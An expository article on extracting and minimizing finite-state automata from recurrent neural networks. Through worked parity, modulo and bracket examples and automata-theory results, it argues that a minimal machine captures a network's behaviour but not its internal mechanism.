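# Behavior and mechanism in minimized automata extracted from neural networks

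## Finite-state machines, recurrent networks and two kinds of sameness

A finite-state machine is a mathematical model of a device that reads a sequence of symbols and responds to it. The machine is always in one of finitely many states. Each symbol moves it to a next state, and the state determines the output. A neural network, by contrast, is a large collection of connected numerical units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network produces the right outputs. People can inspect every number in such a network and still have little idea how it works.

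Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to make neural networks easier to understand by extracting finite-state machines from them. They take a trained network, build a machine that imitates it, and often reduce that machine to the smallest one that gives the same outputs. The result can be small enough to draw on a page. If the extraction went well, the machine accurately describes what the network does, but separate evidence is needed to show that it also describes how the network does it.

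### States, symbols and running parity

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of a finite set of states, a finite alphabet of input symbols, a transition function that maps each state and symbol to exactly one next state, a start state, and a set of accepting states. The DFA begins in the start state and reads a string one symbol at a time. It accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise.

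A Moore machine has an output for each state instead of an accepting set. The output might be a letter, a number or an action such as "turn left". A DFA is a Moore machine with two outputs, accept and reject.

Take the task of running parity: after each bit, say whether the number of ones so far is odd. Two states are enough.

| State | Output | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
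| Even (start) | even | Even | Odd |
| Odd | odd | Odd | Even |

On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the machine passes through Odd, Odd, Even, Odd. However long the input, it stores only one bit, not the number of ones or their positions. Making Odd the only accepting state turns it into a DFA for strings with an odd number of ones.

This yes-or-no format owes much to Rabin and Scott's 1959 paper, *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*. They treated the automaton as a black box and said openly that they were concerned not "with how the machine is built but with what it can do". A physical machine made of wires and relays may pass through several internal conditions between reading one symbol and the next. Rabin and Scott kept only the last of these, because a table of transitions from one reading to the next is enough to reproduce the machine's answers. The word "state" therefore already left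 out some of what happens inside a machine before anyone applied it to a trained network.

### A recurrent network is a state machine too

A recurrent neural network also reads its input one item at a time. From each step to the next it carries a vector of activations, the hidden state. If h(t) is the hidden state and x(t) the input at step t, then

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t)), with output y(t) = g(h(t)).

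The trained weights determine the update function f and the readout g. Together with a starting vector h(0), these define a Moore machine, except that the states are real vectors and there may be infinitely many of them. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, covers both kinds of machine with the definition of a sequential machine, which has a state space, a start state, a transition function and an output function. The definition gives a DFA when the state space is finite and the outputs are 0 and 1, and it also covers recurrent networks, whose states are real vectors.

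In 1967, Marvin Minsky established that neural nets with cyclic connections are equivalent to finite-state machines, as *Nets with circles and finite-state machines* (2002) recounts. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) point out in *Representing Formal Languages* that the state space of a network with continuous activations has a geometry, which a DFA lacks. Two hidden states can be close together or far apart, but a DFA defines no distance between its states.

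A network with a hidden state of just one number can do running parity. Start with h = 1 and let

h(t+1) = h(t) · (1 − 2x(t)).

A one multiplies h by −1 and a zero leaves it unchanged, so the readout can output "odd" whenever h is negative. This network has two reachable hidden states, +1 and −1, which match the rows of the table exactly.

A trained network with a hundred units may end at three different vectors after reading the strings 1, 10 and 111, even though its readout labels all three "odd". These vectors are three separate states unless we choose to ignore every difference that never affects the output, in which case they count as one.

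### Behavior and mechanism

The behavior of a system is the output it gives for every possible input sequence. In symbols, write f\*(h(0), w) for the hidden state that the network reaches from h(0) after reading the whole string w. Its behavior is the function

B(w) = g(f\*(h(0), w)).

Two systems have the same behavior if this function is the same for both on every string, including untested ones. High agreement on a test set is evidence that they have the same behavior, but does not prove it.

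The mechanism of a system is its internal parts, what each one stores, and how they cause the next state and the output. Suppose an engineer builds a device that computes running parity with two one-bit cells, both starting at 0. Cell L flips on every symbol, so it holds the parity of the string's length. Cell Z flips only on zeros. The device outputs "odd" when the two cells differ and "even" when they match. This works because the number of ones is the length minus the number of zeros. On 1, 0, 1, 1 the cells (L, Z) take the values (1,0), (0,1), (1,1), (0,1), and the outputs are odd, odd, even, odd, as before.

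A plain device that keeps the parity of the ones in a single cell gives the same output as the roundabout device on every input. In the roundabout device, the answer can't be read from either cell alone. A zero flips both of its cells but leaves the plain device unchanged. The two devices also fail differently. If Z sticks at 0, the roundabout device starts reporting the parity of the input's length, so a run of zeros produces odd, even, odd, even. If the plain device's cell sticks at 0, the output is always "even".

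A claim about mechanism adds an account of where a system holds information, how it updates that information, and what would happen if someone changed a part. An engineer who only wants correct parity can ignore these details, but they are necessary for repairing the device, editing it or predicting how it will fail.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, makes a similar distinction by setting two criteria for a mechanistic analysis. The analysis must examine the model's internals, such as neurons or intermediate activations, and it must establish cause and effect by intervening on them, for example by disabling a component. A correlation between an activation and some variable does not meet the second criterion.

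### Moore's machines and what experiments leave open

The two questions have been separated since the early years of automata theory. In 1956 Edward Moore, after whom the Moore machine is named, published "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines", which describes thought experiments on a machine that an experimenter can operate but not open. The experimenter feeds in symbols and records the output. Two machines are indistinguishable, in Moore's sense, if no experimenter could tell them apart this way. The plain and roundabout parity devices are indistinguishable in this sense.

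Moore's paper also contains a separate result about finite experiments, which Fields (2012) discusses at length in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*. For any machine and any finite experiment on it, there are other machines that would have produced the same record, even though some further experiment would tell them apart from the original. For instance, a machine could report running parity correctly for a thousand symbols and then output "even" forever. It needs about two thousand states, but an experiment that stops at a thousand symbols can't distinguish it from a true parity machine. Finite observation can therefore show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more.

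That theorem shows that extracting an automaton from sampled behavior is risky. Longer tests reduce the risk in practice but never eliminate it. Indistinguishable machines pose a different problem, which more testing can't solve. An experimenter could know a parity device's output for every string and still have to open the box to find out how many cells it contains.

*Formal Methods, Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (Yodaiken, 2026) defends automata theory against later critics and notes that by the 1960s the field had methods for defining structural as well as behavioral equivalence. Isomorphism is a standard structural test. Two machines are isomorphic if their states can be paired one to one so that start states, transitions and outputs all match. The two parity devices are not isomorphic, because one has two states and the other has four.

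Even isomorphic devices can have different mechanisms in the sense defined above. A device that kept the parity bit in one cell and its opposite in a second would be isomorphic to the plain device but would have an extra part that could break.

Cognitive scientists faced the same problem with computational models of the mind. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, explains two kinds of equivalence with reference to Zenon Pylyshyn's work. Two procedures are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if their intermediate states also correspond one to one and occur in the same order. Pylyshyn insisted on strong equivalence because a science of cognition has to relate regularities of behavior "to causal mechanisms in an organism" (Pylyshyn 1984, in *Constraining Functional Architecture*).

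### From the smallest machine to the network's states

A researcher can extract a machine from a network, minimize it, and correctly find that the result is the smallest machine with the network's behavior. The error is to conclude from this that the machine's states are the network's states and that its transitions are the steps the network goes through.

The premise is about behavior and size, but the conclusion is about mechanism, and the roundabout parity device shows that the premise can be true when the conclusion is false. Its smallest equivalent machine is the two-state table above, but the device itself has four states, has no cell for the parity of the ones, and changes state on every zero. Minimization merges states that lead to the same outputs for every further input (the underlying relation on input strings is called Nerode equivalence). Here it merges (0,0) with (1,1) and (0,1)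 with (1,0), so the minimized machine contains no trace of the two cells.

Few people would defend the inference when it is stated outright. It probably appeals to people because they reasonably prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. Buller objects to that preference in this setting because it assumes that the system under study is efficient. The example is a 1966 experiment in which Saul Sternberg showed people lists of one to six digits and then asked whether a particular digit had been on the list. Response times grew with the length of the list but did not depend on the digit's position, which seems to imply that people scanned the whole list even after they had found the digit. A search that stopped at the target would have given the same answers with less work, but people apparently did not search that way.

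Fields reaches a related conclusion from Moore's theorem, which rules out using "Occam's razor" to infer that there are no states beyond those observed.

We also have little reason to presume that a trained network uses as few hidden states as possible, since ordinary training scores the network on its outputs and does not penalize it for having two hidden states where one would do. The network may still settle into one tight group of vectors for each state of the minimal machine. Checking this requires examining its activations, because the minimal machine would be the same either way.

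The literature does use the language of internal processing, though this language is usually easier to defend in context than in a short quotation. In their history of the field, Barez and colleagues liken recent studies of circuits in language models to early work on "extracting and formalising the internal mechanisms" of recurrent networks as finite automata. The phrase is partly justified, because much of that early work started from the hidden states themselves, often by grouping similar activation vectors and recording which group followed which. Barez and colleagues also warn, a few pages later, that two models with identical input-output behavior "may implement radically different computations". But they don't specify whether their passing remark about mechanisms refers to the automaton before or after minimization. The automaton first read off the groups of activations can preserve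 signs of redundant states in the network, but minimization removes them.

Marzouk instead describes the goal as designing compilers that turn the "DL programs" in a network's weights into symbolic programs that people can analyze and debug. The comparison is apt, perhaps more than Marzouk intended, because a compiler has to preserve what a program computes but can merge, reorder and delete its steps. A faithful copy of the behavior is enough for model checking, where software verifies that a system can never produce some forbidden output, but a reader could not learn from it how the weights carry out the computation.

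Michalenko and colleagues are the most explicit about mechanism. They set out "to explain this internal algorithm of RNNs" by comparing recurrent networks with minimal DFAs. They chose the minimal machine for a practical reason, which was that infinitely many automata accept the same language and a comparison needs one of them. To test the match, they trained classifiers for about 500 languages to predict the minimal machine's current state from the network's hidden state. Accuracy was generally not very high, but it improved when they merged some of the minimal machine's states into coarser groups. Even the smallest correct machine therefore had states that the classifiers could not reliably tell apart using the networks' hidden states.

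## How minimization works and when its result is unique

The strings 1 and 111 both contain an odd number of ones. Appending the same symbols to both adds the same number of ones to each, so a device that computes running parity must give the same answers after 1 as after 111. It must give different answers immediately after 1 and 11. The minimal machine depends only on such comparisons of the answers required after different strings.

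### Nerode equivalence and the Myhill–Nerode theorem

Two input strings u and v are Nerode equivalent for a behavior B if

B(uw) = B(vw) for every string w,

where w may be empty. A string w that makes the two outputs differ is a distinguishing continuation. One of these is enough to prove that u and v are not equivalent. Proving that they are equivalent takes an argument that covers every continuation at once, like the one about 1 and 111.

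A device that reads a number in binary and accepts it if it is divisible by three only needs to remember the remainder after division by three, because appending a digit d to a number n gives 2n + d. The device rejects both 1 and 10, which stand for one and two. Appending a 1 to each gives 11 and 101, which stand for three and five. The device must accept 11 and reject 101, so 1 and 10 belong to different equivalence classes. There are three classes in total, one for each remainder.

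Some behaviors have infinitely many classes, so no finite-state machine can produce them. One example is accepting exactly the strings with as many zeros as ones. No two of the strings 0, 00, 000 and so on are equivalent, because adding n ones balances n zeros and no other number.

In 1957 John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that a DFA with a given behavior exists exactly when the number of classes is finite, and that the smallest such DFA has one state per class. Any two smallest DFAs with the same behavior are isomorphic, which means they differ only in the names of their states. The same is true of Moore machines with more than two outputs.

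The proof constructs a machine whose states are the classes. It starts in the class of the empty string, moves from the class of u to the class of ua on reading symbol a, and outputs B(u) in the class of u. These rules are unambiguous because they don't depend on which member of a class we pick. If u and v are equivalent, they agree on every continuation, including those that begin with a, so ua and va are equivalent too. They also agree on the empty continuation, so B(u) = B(v). After reading any string w, the machine is in the class of w and outputs B(w), as required.

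No correct deterministic machine can have fewer states than there are classes of equivalent strings. If two strings lead such a machine to the same state, its later outputs are the same whatever input follows, so the strings are equivalent. Strings from different classes must therefore lead to different states.

If a correct machine has exactly as many states as there are classes, each state corresponds to exactly one class, and each class to one state. The start state corresponds to the class of the empty string, transitions on each symbol preserve the pairing, and the outputs agree. The machine is therefore the same as the one built from the classes, except possibly for the names of its states.

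This proof holds whatever system produces B. A recurrent network can pass through infinitely many hidden states and still have a behavior with only two classes. Its minimal machine is then unique and has two states, and the quotient map sends each reachable hidden state to one of them.

### Splitting states until every block is stable

In practice, a researcher usually starts with a table of states and transitions that is larger than necessary, rather than with the classes. In the survey *Minimization of Automata*, Berstel, Boasson and colleagues (2010) define the future of a state as the set of strings that lead from it to acceptance. An automaton without unreachable states is minimal when no two states have the same future, so minimizing it means finding the states that share a future. For a Moore machine, the future of a state is the output it leads to on each continuation.

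Moore gave a method for this in the same 1956 paper that introduced his thought experiments. With a preliminary cleanup, it goes as follows:

1. Delete every state that no input string can reach from the start.
2. Put states with the same output into the same block.
3. For each block and each symbol, check whether all the states in the block move to the same block. If they don't, split the block according to where they go.
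4. Repeat step 3 until a full round splits nothing. Each remaining block becomes one state of the minimal machine.

After h rounds, two states share a block exactly when they give the same outputs on every continuation of at most h symbols. Once a round changes nothing, later rounds can't change anything, so the method can determine in finite time whether two states agree on all of the infinitely many continuations. A machine with n states and at least two different outputs starts with at least two blocks and ends with at most n, so at most n − 2 rounds split anything. This is consistent with Moore's theorem about finite experiments, because that theorem concerns a closed device with an unknown number of states, whereas here the whole table is available.

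Starting with separate states and merging those with identical rows in the table does not always minimize an automaton. Berstel and colleagues give a counterexample with two accepting states and one symbol, a, which leads from each state to the other. The rows list different next states, so this method merges nothing. Moore's method starts with both states in one block and never splits it, because a leads from each state to a state in the same block.

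### Two four-state machines for running parity

Machine A counts ones modulo 4. Its states are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and it outputs "odd" in states 1 and 3. Machine B stores the parity of the ones and the last symbol it read. Its states are E0, E1, O0 and O1, where the letter gives the parity and the digit gives the last symbol. It starts in E0, as if it had just read a zero.

| Machine | State | Output | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
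|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (start) | even | 0 | 1 |
| A | 1 | odd | 1 | 2 |
| A | 2 | even | 2 | 3 |
| A | 3 | odd | 3 | 0 |
| B | E0 (start) | even | E0 | O1 |
| B | E1 | even | E0 | O1 |
| B | O0 | odd | O0 | E1 |
| B | O1 | odd | O0 | E1 |

Every state in both machines is reachable, so step 1 deletes nothing.

Grouping machine A's states by output gives the blocks {0, 2} and {1, 3}. Input zero leaves the machine in its current state, so it splits neither block. Input one takes states 0 and 2 to 1 and 3, which share a block, and states 1 and 3 to 2 and 0, which also share a block. Both blocks are therefore stable after one round.

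For machine B, the blocks are {E0, E1} and {O0, O1}. Again, neither block splits, because a zero takes both even states to E0 and both odd states to O0, and a one takes both even states to O1 and both odd states to E1.

In each case, the two blocks and their transitions form the two-state parity table from the previous section. The three strings below show what minimization removed.

| String read | State of A | State of B | State of the minimal machine |
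|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | O1 | Odd |
| 10 | 1 | O0 | Odd |
| 111 | 3 | O1 | Odd |

Machine A is in different states after 1 and 111 because it counts ones, and minimizing it discards that count. Minimizing B discards its record of the last symbol, which separates 1 from 10. The two machines group these strings differently, since A is in the same state after 1 and 10, while B is in the same state after 1 and 111. A machine that counted ones modulo 6 or 100 would also reduce to the same two states.

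The loss depends on the outputs, not on how the machine stores its count. If machine A keeps its transitions but outputs "yes" in state 0 and "no" in the other three, it reports whether the number of ones is a multiple of four. Minimization starts with the blocks {0} and {1, 2, 3}. On a one, state 3 moves to 0 while states 1 and 2 stay in the larger block, so state 3 splits off. In the next round, state 2 moves to 3 and state 1 moves to 2, so they separate as well. Minimization now keeps all four states, although it collapsed the same states and transitions before.

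Changing machine A's output labels could turn it into a multiple-of-four detector. Relabeling machine B could not, because B is in the same state after one 1 as after three 1s. The minimal machine does not show this difference. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, raise the same concern about machines extracted from trained control policies, where minimization can merge "states that are semantically distinct".

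### Faster algorithms with the same result

Moore's method can be slow because it re-examines every state in every round. The worst cases are machines in which each round splits off just one state, like the multiple-of-four detector. With n states and k symbols, the running time then grows in proportion to kn². But Berstel and colleagues report proofs that few automata need more than about log n rounds.

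In 1971 John Hopcroft published a method whose worst-case time grows only as kn log n. It keeps a waiting list of splitters, each consisting of a block W and a symbol a. To process a splitter, the algorithm finds the states that a takes into W and splits every block that contains both some of these states and some other states. If a block that has just been split was on the list, both parts replace it. Otherwise only the smaller part joins the list, because the splits due to the whole block and one part already determine those due to the other. Each time a given state comes back onto the list for a given symbol, its block is at most half as large as when it last left, so this can happen only about log n times.

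Hopcroft's algorithm does not specify which splitter to process next, so it can run in many ways on the same machine. Every run ends with the same blocks as Moore's method, but the intermediate groupings can differ. Berstel and colleagues construct a ten-state automaton for which Moore's first round produces five blocks, and they show that no run of Hopcroft's algorithm on it ever produces this grouping.

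Janusz Brzozowski's method from the early 1960s reverses every transition, swaps the start and accepting states, and makes the result deterministic, then repeats these steps once, without using blocks. It can take exponential time, but it produces the same minimal DFA. For complete deterministic machines, the choice of algorithm therefore affects only the running time.

### Nondeterministic machines

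The uniqueness proof assumes that a string leads to exactly one state. In a nondeterministic automaton, a state may have several next states for the same symbol, or none, and the automaton accepts a string if the string can lead to an accepting state. A DFA is the special case in which every state has exactly one next state for each symbol.

A two-state DFA can recognize the strings of a's and b's that end in a. It keeps track of whether the last symbol was a. A nondeterministic automaton for the same strings can stay in its start state on every symbol, but on an a it can instead move to an accepting state that has no outgoing transitions. If it moves too early, it has no transition for the next symbol and that path fails, so only a move on the final a leads to acceptance.

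Both automata have two states, and one state would not be enough, because a one-state automaton either accepts the empty string or accepts nothing. Both are therefore minimal among nondeterministic automata, but they are not isomorphic. The accepting state in the DFA records that the last symbol was a, while in the other automaton it amounts to a guess that no more symbols will come.

Nondeterminism saves no states in this example, but it often saves some. Berstel and colleagues draw two non-isomorphic nondeterministic automata, both smaller than the minimal DFA, for the strings made of an a, a run of b's or a run of c's, another a, and at least one final b. For strings whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1, a nondeterministic automaton needs only eleven states, while the minimal DFA needs 1,024 because its state has to record the last ten symbols.

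Berstel and colleagues attribute uniqueness in the deterministic case to the fact that each state's future is the full set of acceptable continuations of some string. The accepting state of the guessing automaton lacks this property, because its future contains only the empty string, while every string that ends in a can also continue in other acceptable ways. Automata in which every state's future has this property are called residual, and each regular language has a unique smallest residual automaton. Without that restriction, a language can have several smallest nondeterministic automata, and finding even one is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

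Extraction can produce a nondeterministic automaton even though a trained network with fixed weights is deterministic. When a researcher groups similar hidden states, two vectors in the same group can lead to different groups on the same symbol. The Myhill–Nerode theorem does not apply to the resulting automaton until the researcher repairs the grouping.

### Missing transitions and the Paull–Unger method

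A machine can also be deterministic but incomplete, with no entry for some combinations of state and symbol, as often happens in digital hardware design. Ebersole and Lecoq (1968), in *A Computer Program for Simplifying Incompletely Specified Sequential Machines*, work through the design of a shift register stage, a small circuit that stores one bit and passes it on. Its table has blanks for transitions that cannot occur, so the designer can fill them in whatever way saves the most parts.

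M. C. Paull and S. H. Unger published the standard method for such tables in 1959. It replaces equivalence with a weaker relation called compatibility. *Minimization and Synthesis of the Tail in Sequential Compositions of Mealy Machines* (Larrauri and Bloem, 2021) defines two states as compatible if they give the same outputs on every input sequence that is defined from both. (A Mealy machine attaches its outputs to transitions and a Moore machine attaches them to states, but the argument is the same.) Every state is compatible with itself, and if A is compatible with B then B is compatible with A. But the relation is not transitive, because A can be compatible with B, and B with C, when A is not compatible with C.

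A small example has four states, three input symbols (x, y and z) and two outputs, the actions "left" and "right". Its table comes from recorded runs in which state B never received x.

| State | Output | Next on x | Next on y | Next on z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | left | D | B | C |
| B | left | not recorded | B | C |
| C | left | C | B | C |
| D | right | D | B | C |

States A and C are incompatible, because x leads A to a state that outputs "right" and leaves C in a state that outputs "left". State B is compatible with both, because its row has no entry for the one symbol that could separate it from either of them. D has a different output from the rest. No two of A, C and D can merge, so any reduced machine needs at least three states. B can merge with either A or C.

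| Machine | State | Output | Next on x | Next on y | Next on z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B joins A | AB (start) | left | D | AB | C |
| B joins A | C | left | C | AB | C |
| B joins A | D | right | D | AB | C |
| B joins C | A (start) | left | D | BC | BC |
| B joins C | BC | left | BC | BC | BC |
| B joins C | D | right | D | BC | BC |

Both machines reproduce every recorded transition with three states. On the input y, x, the first ends with the action "right" and the second with "left". The two diagrams also suggest different interpretations of the policy, which the recordings support equally well. In the first machine, y looks like a reset because it returns the system to its start state. In the second, y leads to a state that the machine never leaves, and the action is "left" from then on.

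With more states, merging one pair can force others to merge, and the Paull–Unger method tracks these dependencies. Ebersole and Lecoq divide the method into three stages. The first fills in a chart with a cell for every pair of states. If a pair's outputs conflict, its cell gets an X. Otherwise the cell lists the pairs of next states that would also have to be compatible. Any cell that lists a pair marked X then gets an X too, and this continues until no new X appears. The pairs without an X are compatible.

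The second stage combines compatible pairs into maximal compatibles, which are sets of mutually compatible states to which no other state can be added. The third stage selects some of these sets, or subsets of them, as the states of the new machine. The selection must cover every original state. It must also be closed, meaning that for each selected set and each input, all the next states must lie within a single selected set.

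A collection of sets can cover every state and still not be closed. In a six-state example from Ebersole and Lecoq, the sets {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6} cover all the states, but one input takes members of the first set to states 3 and 6, and neither set contains both. Splitting the first set gives {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, which is closed, so the machine reduces to three states. Ebersole and Lecoq note that other three-state results are possible. Their program left the choice of sets to a person, who entered a list at a typewriter, and the program reported whether the list was closed.

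The selected sets may also overlap, unlike the blocks in Moore's method. In the left-right example, {A, B}, {B, C} and {D} form a valid selection with B in two sets. Since y leads to B, the designer can send each y transition to either {A, B} or {B, C}, which produces additional three-state machines.

*Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines* (Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues, 2022) describes a further complication when a specification permits several outputs. Suppose one state may output 1 or 2, another 2 or 3, and a third 1 or 3. Each pair of states shares a permitted output, but no output is permitted in all three, so checking pairs is not enough to show that a set of states can be merged. Their algorithm uses a general-purpose logic solver to check whether a given number of sets is enough, and raises the number until it is.

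This kind of search is probably unavoidable in the worst case. Hopcroft's algorithm minimizes complete machines efficiently, but deciding whether an incomplete machine has an implementation with at most n states is NP-complete, as noted by Larrauri and Bloem and by Renkin and colleagues. Even when a program finds a smallest machine, it may not be the only one. Renkin and colleagues write that their reduced machines "are not equivalent, but they are compatible" with the original specification.

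That freedom is useful to engineers. Larrauri and Bloem study pairs of machines in which the first feeds its outputs to the second. If the first never produces certain sequences, a smaller machine can replace the second, even if it would respond differently to those sequences. In this setting, the blanks stand for inputs that cannot arrive.

A blank in a table made from recordings may only mean that the runs were too short. For example, in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) build the transition tables of game-playing networks from transitions seen in recorded runs, and cite Paull and Unger for the minimization. If a blank stands for a transition that could happen, filling it in to remove a state amounts to predicting what the network would do, and the only basis for the prediction is that it makes the diagram smaller.

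A researcher can restore uniqueness in two ways. One is to run the network on the missing input and record what happens, which works if the input is possible and the researcher can produce it. The other is to send every missing transition to an extra state with the output "unknown". In the example, this gives a unique minimal machine with five states, since x now separates B from both A and C. But B might be separate only because the recordings are incomplete, and more runs could allow it to merge with another state.

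### Probabilities that are nearly equal

The same failure of transitivity appears when the outputs are probabilities. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, consider language models, which assign a probability to each possible next symbol after any string, including an end-of-string symbol. A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton does this with deterministic transitions between finitely many states, each with one such distribution. The difficulty is deciding when two distributions count as the same.

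Requiring distributions to be exactly equal would preserve the uniqueness theorem but would merge very few states in practice, because a trained network may give a symbol a probability of 0.500 after one string and 0.501 after another. A natural alternative is to treat two distributions as the same if no symbol's probability differs by more than some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.15, a probability of 0.5 matches both 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.4 does not match 0.6.

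Carrasco and colleagues work through a three-state automaton whose states give the symbol a probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Under the same tolerance, a learner can keep all three distributions apart, group 0.5 with 0.4, or group 0.5 with 0.6. The first choice gives three states. The second also gives three, because the two grouped states move on the next a to states in different groups, which separates them again. The third gives two, so in this example even the size of the result depends on an arbitrary choice.

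Sometimes no finite grouping exists, even though a very small machine would fit. Carrasco and colleagues construct a model over a single symbol that gives the symbol a probability of 0.4 after strings of certain lengths and 0.6 after all others. The gaps between those lengths keep growing. A one-state machine that always gives 0.5 is within 0.1 of this model everywhere. But the model has infinitely many strings of which no two match, because adding the same continuation to any two of them can lead to a probability of 0.4 after one and 0.6 after the other. A learner that groups strings by whether their futures match would therefore need infinitely many groups and would never find the one-state machine.

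They fix this by replacing the tolerance with a true equivalence. One option is quantization, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and treats two distributions as the same if, for every symbol, their probabilities fall into the same bin. Another is to compare only the most likely next symbols. These relations are transitive, so the argument behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem works again. Carrasco and colleagues prove that the classes define a unique quotient, and that no automaton equivalent to the original under the chosen relation has fewer states than this quotient.

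The minimized automaton still depends on the choice of bins. Three bins group 0.34 with 0.66 but separate 0.66 from 0.67. They also group the probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so the three-state example shrinks to a single state. With seven bins, these probabilities fall into different bins and all three states remain.

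## What the minimal machine proves about the network

If a network gives the same outputs as a minimal machine on every string, then strings that lead to different states in the machine must also lead to different hidden states in the network. A function therefore maps each reachable hidden state to the machine's current state. The network's internal workings can still differ from the machine's, as the roundabout parity device showed.

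### The quotient map

This function is the quotient map, q. To find q(h) for a reachable hidden state h, take any prefix w that leads the network to h and look up its Nerode class, [w]:

q(f\*(h(0), w)) = [w].

Since the classes are the states of the minimal machine, [w] is also the state that the machine reaches on w.

Several prefixes may lead to the same h, so the definition works only if they all belong to one class. They do, by the same argument as in the Myhill–Nerode proof. If u and v lead a deterministic system to the same state, its outputs agree on every continuation, so u and v are equivalent.

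The other properties follow quickly. The map reaches every state of the minimal machine, because each class contains some prefix and the network is in some hidden state after reading it. Outputs match because both systems output B(w) after w. For transitions, let δ be the transition function of the minimal machine. If w leads the network to h, then wa leads it to f(h, a), while the machine moves from [w] to [wa]. Therefore

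q(f(h, a)) = δ(q(h), a).

*Automata theory in nominal sets* (2014) gives essentially this argument for automata that may have infinitely many states. Knorozova and Ronca (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades*, prove the result for systems with continuous states, including recurrent networks. They also show that if the outputs are discrete and the update and readout functions are continuous, then q is continuous, meaning that all reachable hidden states close enough to h map to the same minimal state as h. A threshold readout is continuous on the reachable hidden states if none of them lies exactly on the threshold.

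To see why, suppose h maps to state A of a finite minimal machine, but some hidden states arbitrarily close to h map to another state B. Some continuation z separates A from B, so running z from h gives a different output than running it from any of those nearby states. But the output after z depends continuously on the starting vector, so it can't jump between discrete values at arbitrarily small distances.

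"Close enough" can become very close indeed. Consider a one-unit parity network that starts at h = 1 and halves its activation at every step:

h(t+1) = h(t) · (1 − 2x(t)) / 2.

After t symbols, h is either 2⁻ᵗ or −2⁻ᵗ, and its sign gives the parity. The network is always correct in exact arithmetic, but its even and odd states both approach zero as the input gets longer. With 64-bit floating-point numbers, h rounds to zero after a little over a thousand symbols, and a readout that outputs "odd" only for negative values then outputs "even" from then on.

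Casey (1996) showed in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* that a recurrent network can act as a finite-state machine only if its hidden states "mimic" those of the minimal machine. As *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* explains, this result concerns robust computation. Each state of the machine corresponds to a closed region of the network's state space, and these regions have nonempty interiors and do not overlap. The halving network fails this requirement because its margin for error shrinks to zero.

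Casey's result probably comes closest to justifying a mechanistic reading of the minimal machine. But in that result, regions of hidden states mimic the machine, and a region can contain any amount of further structure. For example, a network that counts ones modulo 4 has an even region and an odd region, each containing two separate groups of hidden states.

### At least n hidden states

Prefixes from different classes can't lead to the same hidden state. So if the minimal machine has n states, the network has at least n reachable hidden states and needs at least log₂(n) bits of memory. Tracking parity takes one bit. Tracking the remainder after division by three takes about 1.6 bits, so a device with binary cells needs two cells.

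If each of d hidden units stores p bits, the network has at most 2^(dp) hidden states, so dp must be at least log₂(n). Without a limit on precision, a single unit can take infinitely many values, so the bound does not constrain the number of units.

The network may have far more states than the bound requires. The modulo-4 counter uses four states to report parity and the halving network uses infinitely many, but both have the same two-state minimal machine.

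The bound also applies to the hidden state as a whole. In the roundabout parity device, q has to compare cells L and Z and returns Odd if they differ.

For the same reason, swapping entire hidden states between runs can't test a claim about mechanism. If a researcher replaces the hidden state reached on v with the one reached on u, the network continues as if it had read u, because it carries nothing else forward. The minimal machine therefore predicts the outputs after the swap correctly for every network that behaves as it does. Only changes to part of the hidden state can show how the parts work together.

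### Parity on a circle

The quotient map can exist in a form that standard tools miss. Suppose a network with two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, counts ones modulo 4 by moving its hidden state (h₁, h₂) around a circle. The state starts at (1, 0). Each 1 in the input rotates it by 90 degrees, and each 0 leaves it in place.

| Ones modulo 4 | Angle | (h₁, h₂) | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | (1, 0) | even |
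| 1 | 90° | (0, 1) | odd |
| 2 | 180° | (−1, 0) | even |
| 3 | 270° | (0, −1) | odd |

The two even points lie opposite each other, and so do the two odd points. The quotient map is h₂² − h₁², which equals 1 at the odd points and −1 at the even points.

Researchers often look for a variable in a network by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read it from the activations. A linear probe computes a score a·h₁ + b·h₂ + c and outputs "odd" if the score is positive. The scores are c + a and c − a at the even points, and c + b and c − b at the odd points, so each pair adds up to 2c. A correct probe would need the even pair's sum to be zero or negative and the odd pair's sum to be positive, so no linear probe can be correct.

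The best straight line classifies three of the four points correctly. Logistic regression, a common way to train linear probes, does worse. If the four points are equally frequent, the symmetry of the circle makes both weights zero, and the probe assigns a probability of one half to "odd" everywhere. A researcher could easily conclude that the network does not represent parity, even though its output always gives the correct parity.

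Many networks end in a linear layer, which couldn't read parity from this circle either. In such a network, a linear probe can recover the current output, but it may not be able to distinguish states that differ only in later outputs.

Suppose the network outputs "wait" after every bit and reports the parity only after a third symbol, "?". A third unit, h₃, takes the value h₂² − h₁² after "?" and 0 after any bit. The final layer can then be linear because it needs only h₃. Since "?" might come next, the network must still keep track of the parity between queries, but no linear probe can find the parity during that time.

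If a network behaves exactly right, a probe that can't recover the minimal state has failed to decode information that is present. The poor probe accuracies that Michalenko and colleagues reported have at least two possible explanations. Their networks may not have behaved exactly like the target machines, or the information may have been in a form that the probes couldn't read.

### Nested brackets

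Even when every state of the minimal machine matters, a list of those states can describe the memory poorly. Consider strings of round and square brackets in which every bracket closes in the right order and at most ten are open at once. If no more brackets open after "([", the next two must be "]" and then ")". A device that checks such strings has to remember the open brackets in order, as a stack that grows and shrinks at one end.

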